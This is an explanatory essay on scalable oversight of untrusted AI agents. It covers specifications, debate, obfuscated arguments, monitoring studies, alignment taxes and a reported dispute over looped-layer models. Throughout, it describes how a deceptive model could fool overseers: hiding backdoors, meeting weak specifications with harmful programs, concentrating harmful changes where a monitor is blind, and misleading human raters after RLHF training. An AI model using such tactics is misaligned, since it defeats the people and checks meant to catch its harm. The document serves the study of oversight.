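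These rates are for 2025 models, and current models can do considerably more. Two signs of this are the zlib conversion and *Formally verified 3D CSG*, a developer's account of a program that combines three-dimensional shapes. An AI model wrote more than 1,000 lines of code and over 60,000 lines of Lean proof for the shape program, and a person needs to read only the 93-line specification. Two successes don't establish a success rate, though, and both programs do something unusually easy to define.

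### Specifications that a bad program can meet

The overseer now has to check only those 93 lines. If they are wrong, the 60,000 lines of proof establish the wrong statement. According to the Lean Language Reference, Lean can verify that a statement has been proved, but not that it is the intended statement.

A specification is too weak if a useless or harmful program can also meet it. The table gives some examples for the invoice company.

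| Specification | A bad program that meets it |
|---|---|
| No customer's total is negative | Charges everyone £0 |
| Every item on the invoice is on the order | Leaves out half the items |
| The new program computes the same totals as the old one | Also copies account details to a file |
| Only the billing code reads account details | Overcharges everyone |

An untrusted model that writes its own specification could choose one of these, and the proof would still be valid. Even an honest model has to resolve ambiguities. Suppose the engineers ask for a 20% discount on orders over £100. They may not have thought about whether the £100 includes tax, but a formal specification has to settle it. Bastounis and colleagues show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in the worst case, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever ends. This rules out a general program that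 translates every request correctly, though people can still specify a discount.

The company can have its engineers write the specification, and comparator will reject a proof of anything else, but few programmers know how to write such a specification. Sharing specifications would also help. In a Lean community (2025) discussion, Jason Rute argued for agreed ways to specify target theorems, so that others can check whether a claimed proof proves them.

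When the task is to speed up an existing program, the old program can serve as the specification. The agent would prove that the new program gives the same total as the old one for every possible order. The engineers wouldn't need to describe tax law in logic, though the new program would inherit any mistakes in the old one. They could also prevent the program from copying account details by requiring a restricted language in which a function that returns a total can do nothing else.

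Overseers could also test a specification before relying on it by asking several models to write the worst program they can that still meets it. If any of them writes a bad one, the specification is too weak. If none does, that is weaker evidence that the specification is adequate, especially if the untrusted model is better at finding such programs than the models used for the test.

### Work that nobody can specify

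For some work, even the most skilled person could not write a specification. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program* describes an experiment from July 2026 in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to investigate questions from two unpublished research papers. The researchers behind the original papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents' failings included poor judgement about what is worth publishing and uncreative responses to flaws in the research design.

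A proof checker could have confirmed the mathematics in such a paper, but not that its question was worth asking. No one can prove that an invoice is easy to read or that customers will like it, either. The people best able to judge such things may disagree, and a weaker overseer has no small program that can check them.

### Proving one safety property

Necula's proofs were meant to show that a program was safe to run, not that it was correct. In one of his examples, a function adds up the numbers in a list, and the proof establishes that it reads only valid memory and that its result, if it finishes, is a whole number. A function that always returned 0 would also pass, but neither function could read or corrupt the memory of the program that runs it, which is what the receiver wanted to know.

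This approach makes the specification problem smaller. The receiver writes one safety policy before seeing any program and applies it to all of them, so its engineers can spend weeks on that policy instead of writing a new specification for each change. If a property is hard to prove for a particular program, the agent can add a check that stops the program before it violates the property. The check slows the program somewhat and may stop it when it should have continued.

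The invoice company could require a proof that a customer's account details never leave the billing database except to appear on that customer's own invoice. If the agent had to prove this for the whole program after each change, the proof would have failed as soon as the agent added the temporary file, and the shared folder and download page could not have exposed any account details. The engineers would only have had to foresee that account details need protection, not the three steps that might leak them. They would still need another way to check whether the program overcharged anyone.

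## The argument that legible outputs close the gap

Readable notes, restricted code and machine-checked proofs all rely on the same argument, that a weak overseer can judge a strong model reliably if the model has to put its work into the right form. The argument has five premises:

1. Checking a well-presented output takes less ability than producing it.
2. Something that the overseer trusts can enforce the required form.
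3. A model that wants to deceive can't fit harm into that form unnoticed.
4. The overseer has whatever knowledge the output does not supply.
5. All of this stays true as the model gets further ahead of the overseer.

Suppose the invoice company accepts only short changes with a written justification for each step. The rule protects the company only if the engineers can follow a justification more easily than they could invent one, and if something rejects the changes that break the rule. An agent trying to leak account details must be unable to do so through short, well-justified changes. The engineers must also know things that aren't in any justification, such as which programs can read the server's temporary files. These conditions must also hold for next year's agent.

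### Is checking easier than producing?

For some problems, checking an answer is easier than finding one. Adding up the distances on a travelling salesman's route takes far less work than finding a short route. Many other problems may also become easier to check than to solve if a second strong model helps the overseer. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, breaking the disputed claim into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can settle alone.

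Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation made up of s elementary logical operations, reading log₂ s + 3 bits (yes-or-no facts) is enough. With a million operations, that is about 23 bits. The result assumes debaters who always find the best argument, so it shows only what debate can do in principle.

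Measurements on real models are less clear. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very difficult mathematics problems and then graded their own steps. The share of steps they graded correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This is a low bar, because the two shares would be equal for a model that approved every step. Each model was also checking its own work, not a stronger model's.

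*Variation in Verification* (2025) compared solutions from weaker and stronger models. Verifiers accepted nearly all the right answers from strong models, but found their wrong answers harder to detect than those from weak models. A weak model often contradicts itself, which makes the mistake easier to notice. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the rest of the solution shows no sign of the error. Good presentation can therefore help verifiers accept right answers without helping them reject wrong ones.

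### Flaws that neither side can find

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. It isn't, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. The debater argues that no number from 2 to 50 divides it, and that no number from 51 to 92 does either. If both parts were true, the number would be prime, since 93 × 93 is larger than 8,633. An honest opponent can find 89 by trial and object to the second part.

With a number several hundred digits long, the opponent may have no such reply. A quick test still shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one part of the argument is false. To say which part, the opponent would need to find a factor, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. If the opponent picks a part anyway, the dishonest debater splits it again, and the judge sees one plausible step after another.

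Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020. They had watched people debate physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater can't win by insisting that the argument must contain a mistake, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument.

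An obfuscated argument can meet any rule about form. Each step may be short, readable and easy to grade, but the overseer may still have to check nearly all of them to find an error. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

One solution is to make the model write out a complete argument that answers every plausible objection. For software, this means documenting how and why every piece of code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) calls this a significant sacrifice, because the main attraction of debate was that nobody had to write or read the whole argument. In the paper's example of debate, a model submits a large code change and another model objects to one function. The two narrow their dispute to which version of a library the company runs, and a person can look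 that up without reading the change.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different debate that keeps this advantage. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, rather than find the false one. The prover must then dispute one of these probabilities as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and human judgement settles the last round. The prover gets a larger reward for correctly pointing out a larger error.

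Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover chooses is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can match any dishonest prover, on average, while using a comparable amount of computation.

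An honest prover can win only if it can answer every subclaim it puts forward and uses few subclaims at a time. The second condition matters because the estimator's computation grows steeply with the number of subclaims. Going from two to ten multiplies the bound on that computation by about 80 million.

The other condition is stability, which means the conclusion must not depend too delicately on any subclaim. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with a probability of at most ρε, so a small ρ means a stable argument. With ten true subclaims, for example, ρ is 2 if the conclusion changes only when at least half of them fail, and 10 if a single failure is enough to change it.

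With d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1). For three levels of ten subclaims each, the reward is 1/16 for the stable argument and 1/10,000 for the fragile one. The estimator must be precise enough to keep a dishonest prover's winnings well below this reward, and the computation it needs grows with the square of that precision. The fragile argument therefore needs about 390,000 times as much computation as the stable one.

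This is a serious limit for safety claims. "No part of this program leaks account details" is as fragile as a claim can be, since a single leak makes it false. "The program computes the right totals" can be much more stable if many overlapping tests support it. When no stable argument exists, the debate rejects the prover's claim even if it is true. This protects the overseer, but the company can't use the work. The theorem's original definition of stability was faulty. Three other researchers found and fixed the error, and joined as authors of the July 2026 version.

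### Enforcing the form

Ordinary software, such as a type checker, enforces a form well when someone can state the form exactly.

Language models are much less dependable at this, even when the rule is simple. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine of them, acting as monitors, could detect when a value in a request was the wrong kind for its field, such as a date where a customer number belongs. A 20-line program got the best possible score. The models scored 30 to 49 points lower, with an average gap of 39. More capable models showed no clear advantage, although nine models are too few to rule out a modest one.

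The models could recognise the mismatches. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised accuracy to at least 99.7%. So the monitors had mainly needed to be told what to compare. The invoice company should leave such rules to software and give its monitor explicit instructions for the rest.

Software can't enforce some rules. For example, no program can decide whether a justification is clear to an engineer, so the company needs a person or a trained verifier to enforce that rule. Either one has weaknesses that a model can learn to exploit.

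### Wrong answers and harmful right ones

A model can do harm in two ways while keeping to an approved form. It can submit a wrong output that the overseer accepts, as OpenAI's sneaky provers did, or a correct output that also does something harmful. For example, a program can meet a weak specification and still do harm, and a series of permitted steps can together leak a file.

Completeness and soundness require only that the overseer accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, so a correct output that also does harm can satisfy both. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can be honest, stay within its task and still pursue a hidden objective or disclose information it should not. The invoice agent might defend a change by quoting real customers' account details as evidence. Everything it says would be true and the judge would reach the right verdict, but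 anyone who read the debate would have the details. To prevent this, an overseer has to check for the harm itself, here by searching the debate for account details, because better judgement about who is right would not help.

A model may also learn to mislead people without any aim to deceive. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people approve of. A second model, the reward model, usually stands in for the people during training.

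One task was to answer questions about long stories. The other was to write programs, with a training reward for passing the two simplest tests. Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

| Task | Wrong outputs people accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
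| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved more outputs after training, but accuracy barely improved. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which the programs passed. When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead, wrong outputs misled people far less often.

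Later work casts doubt on what caused these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. In 86 to 88% of cases, the truncated text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

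They reran the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They didn't repeat the part with human judges or the other two settings. They also found that training for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

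Chandna and colleagues still accept that training for approval can give a model reason to mislead. The original experiment provides little evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect, but it shows what can happen when the grader lacks the facts needed to recognise a right answer. An overseer of a much stronger model may often lack those facts.

### What a reviewer can guarantee against any strategy

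Experiments test only the deceptions a model happened to learn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* examines what a limited reviewer can guarantee against every strategy a model could use, without knowing how the model reached its answer.

Its main example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes. The organiser first lists every requirement, for instance that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap. She then picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with fixed records. If the schedule breaks that requirement and she compares the entries correctly, the schedule fails the check whatever the model says.

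Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. With 100 requirements and one of them broken, q is 0.99. Let c be the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly. A false claim then passes a check with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks with a probability of at most q̄ⁿ. The organiser rejects the schedule at the first failed check, and accepts it once q̄ⁿ is no larger than the risk she is willing to take. The paper proves that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays within that limit, even if the model adapts its answers to her earlier questions.

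This protection can require many checks. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.991, and she needs 332 passed random checks to limit the risk to 5%. Under the same assumption about her errors, going through the entire list twice would take 200 checks and limit the risk to 1%. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find a single flaw. Each extra check also gives her another chance to reject a correct schedule by mistake.

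Random checks work much better when any error affects many of the possible checks. To test a claimed product of two large tables of numbers, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. Arithmetic guarantees that a wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In the paper's example, five tests keep the risk of accepting a wrong product at 3.3%, and a correct product has at least a 91% chance of acceptance. Those figures rely on an assumption about the reviewer's reliability that no one has yet tested on people.

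That assumption has to hold throughout the exchange, including when the model gives accurate answers but arranges them in a way that makes them harder to check. A fixed format can help because it gives the model less freedom to confuse the reviewer. If every answer about the schedule must consist of two entries, each with a start and end time, the organiser's error rate is easier to measure and harder for the model to influence.

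The guarantee doesn't extend to much of what the invoice company needs. It applies to one fixed claim, so it doesn't cover side effects the claim leaves out. The paper also excludes questions about how a program behaves on every input, which is what the engineers want to know about a new invoice program.

### Knowledge that the output leaves out

A justification for the faster invoice program might include the line "temporary files on this server are private". Anyone can read it, and its role in the argument is obvious, but an engineer who doesn't know how the server is set up can't tell whether it is true.

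Weak verifiers often lack knowledge in this way. Clearer reasoning did not detectably help a small monitor with graduate-level science. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a similar problem in conversations where nobody had told the prover to deceive. A verifier model questioned the prover and could accept its answer, reject it or ask for more. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the prover's first answer unchanged.

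| Questions | Prover and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 14.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0% | 32.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.5% | 36.9% |

On the harder questions, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. This may be because it challenged only the parts it partly understood. Gemini's approval was informative on the same questions, but Gemini still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

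A developer can reduce the problem by requiring the model to support each factual claim with a record that the overseer can look up. For the claim about temporary files, the record could be the server's list of permissions. Weak overseers are better at comparing a claim with a record than at judging it from their own knowledge. They still have to trust the record and notice when the model has left out a fact that matters.

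### Measuring oversight across a wider gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chance of success depends on how far it is behind. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer's rating in a game is G and the attacker's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 1 in 11. Each model received separate ratings as an overseer and as an attacker in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, which they used as a rough measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise linearly with general ability, and level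 off once the model has mastered the game.

| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Overseer's estimated success, 400 points behind in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Avoid discovery by five villagers | 13.5% |
| Debate | Win over the judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malicious fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time. All four estimates also assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so if two steps each work 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time.

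Backdoor Code is the game most like the invoice company's situation. Attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, which is a concern if the gap between them widens. However, attackers gained mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no more likely to fool the overseer.

These figures are a poor guide to current systems. Engels and colleagues told the attackers to misbehave but didn't train them to, and many of the backdoors were obvious to people. The games also didn't require legible outputs, and in Backdoor Code the researchers removed all the comments before the overseer read the program. The figures show roughly what happens without a legibility requirement, and only a matching experiment with one could show how much it helps.

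More recent experiments suggest that the size of the gap alone doesn't determine the result. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with and without a critic. The critic was the same strong model in another role, and could agree or disagree with the answer.

| Strong model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
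|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash was the furthest behind and still gained 14 points. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges summarised its objections rather than checking them. In the first three, judges accepted fewer wrong answers, which is the improvement an overseer most needs. A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Elasky and colleagues regard their explanation as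 a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

The best form may also depend on how weak the overseer is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models resolve their disagreement step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with the step-by-step format, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. The debate probably gave the stronger judges information that the weakest could not use. A developer that upgrades its monitor may therefore need to change the required form.

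People may respond differently from weaker models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges knew about a topic before the debate and used the same debater throughout. The people corrected their judgements, but the weaker models didn't. This is a reason not to use a small model as a stand-in for engineers when testing whether they can follow an agent's work.

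The widening gap matters least when the checker is a fixed program such as Lean's kernel, because a more capable model can get an invalid proof accepted only by finding a bug. It matters more when the checker is a trained verifier, because OpenAI's prover-verifier training worked convincingly only when the verifier was neither too weak nor too close to the prover in capability.

### Which outputs meet the premises

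The argument is strongest for outputs that software can check, and much weaker for ordinary code and prose.

| Output | Easier to check than to produce | Who can enforce the form | Harm it can still contain | Knowledge the overseer must supply | As the gap widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Yes | Software | Anything the specification allows | What to specify | Holds, apart from bugs in the checker |
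| Action from a fixed list | Usually | Software | Permitted steps that combine badly | What the arguments refer to | The list holds, but judging the steps gets harder |
| Written mathematical solution | Often, unless the flaw is well hidden | A trained verifier | A subtle mistake | Little, for simple problems | Uncertain |
| Ordinary code with an explanation | Sometimes | Software for syntax and size, people for clarity | Side effects and flaws that look accidental | A lot | Doubtful |

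How much these weaknesses matter depends on the model. An honest but opaque model makes mistakes, but it doesn't choose ones the overseer is likely to miss. For such a model, a legibility requirement mainly has to make checking easier, though the overseer still has to know enough about the subject. Past results are also a reasonable guide, so a monitor that caught 95% of the model's mistakes last month will probably catch about the same share this month if the work is similar. Long arguments remain a risk because they can contain a mistake that neither the model nor the overseer can find. Training for approval can also make the model's mistakes more convincing.

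A deceptive model can choose where to make its mistakes. Suppose the 5% that the monitor missed all involved the permissions on temporary files. An agent that discovered this could put every harmful change there, and the monitor would catch none of them. Against such an agent, the company needs a check that works for every strategy. At present, that means using software or a simple comparison to verify a property that someone has stated exactly. By definition, the developer of an untrusted model can't establish whether the model is deceptive. The invoice company can therefore use last month's 95% to estimate how many ordinary bugs will get through, but not to decide whether its customers' account details are safe.

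## What the requirement costs and when it is worth paying

The invoice company can't rule out that its agent is deceptive, so it has to decide how much to give up for protection. The legibility tax is the accuracy, computing power and time that a developer loses by accepting only outputs its overseer can check. The term adapts the older "alignment tax", which LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines as what a developer gives up to make sure that an AI system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The alignment tax can be zero, in which case nobody has a reason to use the unaligned system, or so high that the aligned system loses all its performance.

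### Kinds of tax

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, distinguished three kinds of alignment tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability at some task. A development tax is the effort and money that go into aligning the model, including researchers' time and pay for people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, had cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was based on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months, but by 2022 OpenAI could do the same work in three by reusing data and code. A performance tax doesn't shrink with practice this way, because it recurs on every task.

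Leike also proposed measuring lost performance as the extra computing needed to recover it. If a developer has to run the model twice on every task and keep the better result, the tax is 100%. OpenAI's prover-verifier training, for example, reduced the share of problems its model solved from about 80% to about 60%. If attempts failed independently, two attempts would include a right answer 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the time, so a 100% tax would more than make up the loss. In practice, a model tends to fail the same problems again, and someone has to recognise the right attempt, though checkable solutions make that easier.

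For a legibility requirement, it helps to separate five costs:

- The model may get more answers wrong.
- It may need more computation for the same result.
- Reviewers may have more to read, and more false alarms to investigate. They may also save time, as people did with OpenAI's helpful prover, whose solutions they judged faster as training went on.
- Some tasks may become impossible. If the rules forbid a step that a task needs, no number of attempts will succeed, so Leike's conversion into computing gives no finite answer.
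- Customers may move to a competitor that doesn't pay any of this.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers can easily switch models. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which became more widely used, although they also differed in other ways. But the tax can be negative, as it was when most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. Some customers might likewise pay more for work they can check.

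### One language, for a small loss

DeepSeek-AI measured how much a very simple requirement reduced a model's performance. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained a model called R1-Zero with almost no rules about how it should reason, because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

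For the next model, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

DeepSeek-AI added a second reward to the one for the task, equal to the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. If the target is English and 180 of the 200 words are English, this reward is 0.9. If a right answer earns 1 point, a right answer with half its reasoning in English earns 1.5 in total, and a wrong answer with all its reasoning in English earns 1.

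DeepSeek-AI tested the effect of the language reward by training a model with 7 billion parameters both with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more without the reward, but with it kept to one language, scored about the same in mathematics and did slightly worse at coding. *DeepSeek-R1* plots these scores but doesn't state how much the coding score fell, and we can't tell from one small model whether the drop would stay slight in a large one.

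The finished R1 matched R1-Zero on AIME, scoring 79.8%, even though its reasoning was more readable. Its other training may have made up for some loss in accuracy. The computing for R1 and its training data cost about $92,000 at rental prices, on top of $202,000 for R1-Zero. Only part of the $92,000 went toward readability, since the same training also taught R1 to write and to answer general questions.

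This requirement is easy to meet, but it helps an overseer little. An agent that weakens a test and describes the change as a routine repair fully meets it, as long as the description is in English.

### Paying with longer reasoning

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found a way to get more informative reasoning without changing how a model is trained. A smaller model at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model thinks, could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing overall.

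In the tests, a monitor answered questions about the outcome of the model's work, the steps the model took and what influenced its answer. OpenAI later ran the same tests on GPT-6 Astra and again found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the larger model uses 10 units of computing per token and writes 1,000 tokens on a task, while the smaller one uses 3 units per token and needs 5,000 tokens. The larger model uses 10,000 units in total and the smaller one uses 15,000, so getting the better evidence takes 50% more computing.

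A company can't necessarily get the same evidence by prompting the model for it. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a finding from the system card that prompting Astra to be more monitorable didn't seem to help monitors catch hacking. A company also can't substitute a smaller model on the hardest tasks if only the largest model at its highest effort can do them.

### The dispute over looped layers

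In autumn 2026 a dispute at OpenAI raised the opposite question of how much efficiency a developer should give up to keep a model's reasoning in writing. A conventional model passes the text through its layers once before writing each token. In a model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, a later layer sends its output back to an earlier one, so some layers run two or more times before the model writes a token. Understanding AI explains that a model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. People can't read the numbers that pass through the loop.

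*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing. A developer that refused to use loops would then need 2 to 10 times as much computing for the same performance, a tax of 100 to 900% by Leike's measure. The studies were of other models, so they don't show how much computing OpenAI saved with Astra.

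On 1 September The Information, a technology publication, reported that Astra used the technique. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report confused and said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". For example, if GPT-4 could take 100 successive steps before writing a token, Astra could take no more than 200. Pachocki said OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

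In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) conceded that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought, but blamed other causes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything. The strongest reason Pachocki sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people need them to defend against other dangerous AI. Pachocki also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

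Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had been pushing for an industry-wide commitment to keep models monitorable. By August, Balesni and others had drafted a proposal for companies to rule out designs that prevent people from seeing a model's written reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

OpenAI dismissed all three around the start of October. It says they broke its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Korbak believes warnings about monitorability were the real reason. In a joint letter, they say OpenAI and other frontier companies should not pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. OpenAI replied that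 it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The public statements don't establish why OpenAI dismissed the three, and knowing the reason would not show whether looping is safe.

The two sides had held similar views on Astra itself. In September Korbak wrote publicly that its monitorability fell because of a jump in intelligence, not because of its architecture. The larger worry was about later models. If a little looping saves money, more looping may save even more, and competitors can copy it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

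It is still unclear how much the loops contributed to Astra's decline. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large to come from greater capability alone. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without writing were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved 20% of such tasks, Astra would solve about 68%. UK AISI also measured a very large improvement, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the questions in training. OpenAI found in November that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, which gives some support to the researchers' concern about future designs.

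### The methods compared

| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Rewarding a single language | Mathematics about the same, coding slightly worse |
| Prover-verifier training | About half the accuracy gained by ordinary training |
| Translating a finished solution | 56.9% of answers right instead of 57.0%, plus the translator's computing |
| Using a smaller model that reasons longer | Similar ability, more computing |
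| Avoiding looped layers | 2 to 10 times the computing, in studies |
| Restricting an agent to safe Scala code | 41.7% of software problems solved instead of 43.3% |
| Enforcing CaMeL's policies | 4–6 of 21 Slack tasks completed instead of 13–17 |
| Requiring a machine-checked proof | The best 2025 models succeeded on 31–76% of programs, depending on the language; no comparison without proofs |

These results come from different models and tasks, so small differences between rows are not meaningful. Rules that block actions cause the largest measured drop in completed tasks. Translation and the language reward reduce accuracy very little, but there is also little evidence that either helps an overseer find mistakes. Safe Scala causes only a small loss and gives a strong guarantee, but only against leaks while the agent works. None of these figures includes reviewers' time, which a company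 would also have to measure.

### When the requirement pays

For a single output, a legibility requirement is worth its cost if

p × d × H > V + F

where p is the chance that the output contains a harmful attempt, d is the rise in the overseer's catch rate, and H is the harm if the attempt succeeds. V is the value lost through worse, slower or missing work, and F is the cost of extra false alarms. The left side is the harm that the company can expect to avoid.

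A routine code change might alter the layout of an invoice in a program that can't access account details, while a high-stakes change might alter code that reads those details. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the requirement raises the share of problems that overseers catch from 70% to 90% for both changes.

| | Routine change | High-stakes change |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful attempt (p) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
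| Rise in catch rate (d) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Harm if it succeeds (H) | £5,000 | £5,000,000 |
| Expected harm avoided (p × d × H) | £1 | £1,000 |
| Value lost (V) | £5 | £200 |
| Extra false alarms (F) | £0.80 | £40 |
| Net benefit | −£4.80 | £760 |

If the overseer wrongly flags another 2% of routine changes and each false alarm takes £40 of an engineer's time, the added cost averages £0.80 per routine change. For high-stakes changes, the figures are 10% and £400, so the added cost averages £40 per change.

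The company doesn't know p, because its agent is untrusted. It can instead calculate how large p must be for the requirement to break even:

p = (V + F) / (d × H)

This gives about 1 in 170 for the routine change and 1 in 4,200 for the high-stakes one. If the company tests the agent on realistic tasks and never sees a harmful attempt, it would need about 520 tests to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 170, and about 12,500 to be equally confident that it is below 1 in 4,200. These figures assume the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. For high-stakes changes, the company will therefore often have to apply the requirement because it can't show that the requirement is unnecessary.

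The rise in the catch rate, d, is easy to overestimate and can even be negative. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a security simulation by UK AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when given only the record of actions, and 51% when also given the full chain of thought. If the high-stakes requirement had the same effect (d = −0.32), it would add £1,600 of expected harm per change before any other cost.

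Exame notes that OpenAI didn't report the number of cases or explain the result. A plausible explanation in the chain of thought may have led the monitor to miss a suspicious action. UK AISI warned that models from the same family can miss the same problems. One unexplained result doesn't outweigh the many tests in which reading the reasoning helped, but the company should measure d with its own monitor, including on attempts to fool it.

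The formula also leaves out some benefits. A clearer change makes ordinary bugs easier to find and is easier for engineers to modify later. If these benefits are worth more than £5.80 per routine change, the requirement is worth imposing on routine changes even if the agent never attempts harm.

### The trusted model as a ceiling

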